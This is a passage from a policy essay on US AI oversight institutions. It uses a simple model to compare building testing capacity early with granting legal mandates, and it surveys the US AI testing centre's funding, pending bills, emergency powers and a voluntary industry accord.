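Capacity and mandate therefore overlap. But a director can replace a test or hire a different specialist without a vote, so errors in capacity should be easier to correct than errors in a statute. This advantage may shrink as an institution ages, because Pierson's increasing returns apply to a laboratory too. Watney suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission but different theories of how to achieve it, just as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds rival approaches to one technical problem. That would cost more, but the organisations would be less likely to all miss the same problem.

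In the model, capacity can be worth building early even if it doesn't suit every mandate. At *k* = 6, a little over a third of the work has to carry over. If the legislature could amend a bad mandate in three years, the share would have to exceed 60%, and an Office that had spent most of its money on chatbot tests might not reach that.

### Whether capacity lasts without powers

The American testing centre is a discouraging example. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it still gets $10 million a year. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports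 on how safely AI systems performed.

The centre's ties to the White House are also growing closer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Either is possible, but outsiders cannot tell which is happening as long as the centre publishes nothing.

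Putting the centre into law would protect its existence better than its capacity. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorised $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill also capped the number of top technical experts the centre could hire, which would put a limit on its capacity into law.

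In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass a wider AI bill by 3 January that included $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to provide the money separately.

Watney blames the small budget on inertia and low political interest, since hardly anyone opposes a good testing centre. But a body without powers is especially vulnerable to indifference, because AI companies don't need its approval and so lack the reason drug companies have to defend their regulator's budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but it can release its models whether or not they do.

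The British institute, which has no power over companies either, has done much better. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Watney wants to copy for AI, has investigated accidents since 1967 without the power to make rules. But the Board can legally demand evidence, while the AI testing centre can only ask for it. A right to information may therefore be the power that an institution that builds capacity first most needs from the start.

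Some House Republicans have proposed another body of this kind. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including ones involving AI, but would have no power to regulate or enforce rules. A majority of its members would have to vote to open an investigation. A companion bill would pilot a program to bring AI specialists into the federal cybersecurity agency.

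Legal independence may protect an American AI institution less than it once would have. A reader commenting on Bullock's article pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's independence from the President, who can now dismiss its members at will. Congress may also have trouble shielding the head of an AI agency from dismissal.

### If progress is very fast

According to Watney, researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin repeatedly improving itself within one or two years. If the dangerous capabilities arrive in year 1 of the model instead of year 3, waiting still results in a loss of 40. A full mandate results in a loss of 39 at *k* = 6, because the Office does not open until year 4. Capacity first results in a loss of at least 30, because the staff have completed at most a quarter of the build. Starting early therefore gains much less in this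 case, and a shorter lead time would help more than a better choice of strategy. Watney wonders whether people could build technical institutions outside government, where hiring is faster, and attach them to it later if necessary.

Legislatures can also move quickly after a shock. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created NASA and DARPA. Watney expects AI laws to come in similar bursts and wants people to have tested proposals ready, down to the legislative wording. Otherwise, he warns, legislators may pass symbolic laws or rules written by the industry. Drafting takes few resources, and it could shorten the delay that so weakens the capacity-first approach in the model. But a law written just after a disaster tends to fit that disaster, as the history of American financial regulators shows.

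An agency that already has the power it needs can act even faster. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the rule to 16 November, less than three weeks after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention to chip exports. The department needed no new statute, although the loophole had existed for some time before it acted.

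Congress could give the government a similar power over AI models in advance. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model or its use, including use inside the company, if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The wording is not tied to a particular technology, so it could cover a danger nobody has thought of yet.

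But Winter and Bullock left out this kind of emergency power because governments can abuse it. Faster AI development leaves less time to pass a law after the danger becomes clear, so a government that has put off its rules needs such a power more. It also needs the capacity to use that power well, because without skilled testers the Secretary would have to judge a model mostly on what its developer chose to reveal.

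A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until the government has set up an agency to protect the public. If the pause worked, the time needed to set up the agency would no longer be dangerous, and developers would have a strong reason to want it finished. But the public would lose whatever good the paused systems might have done, and developers in other countries could carry on. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

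For now, the United States relies on a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent board to meet by 31 January 2027. If they follow through, much of the new American capacity for checking AI models will belong to the companies or to auditors they pay.
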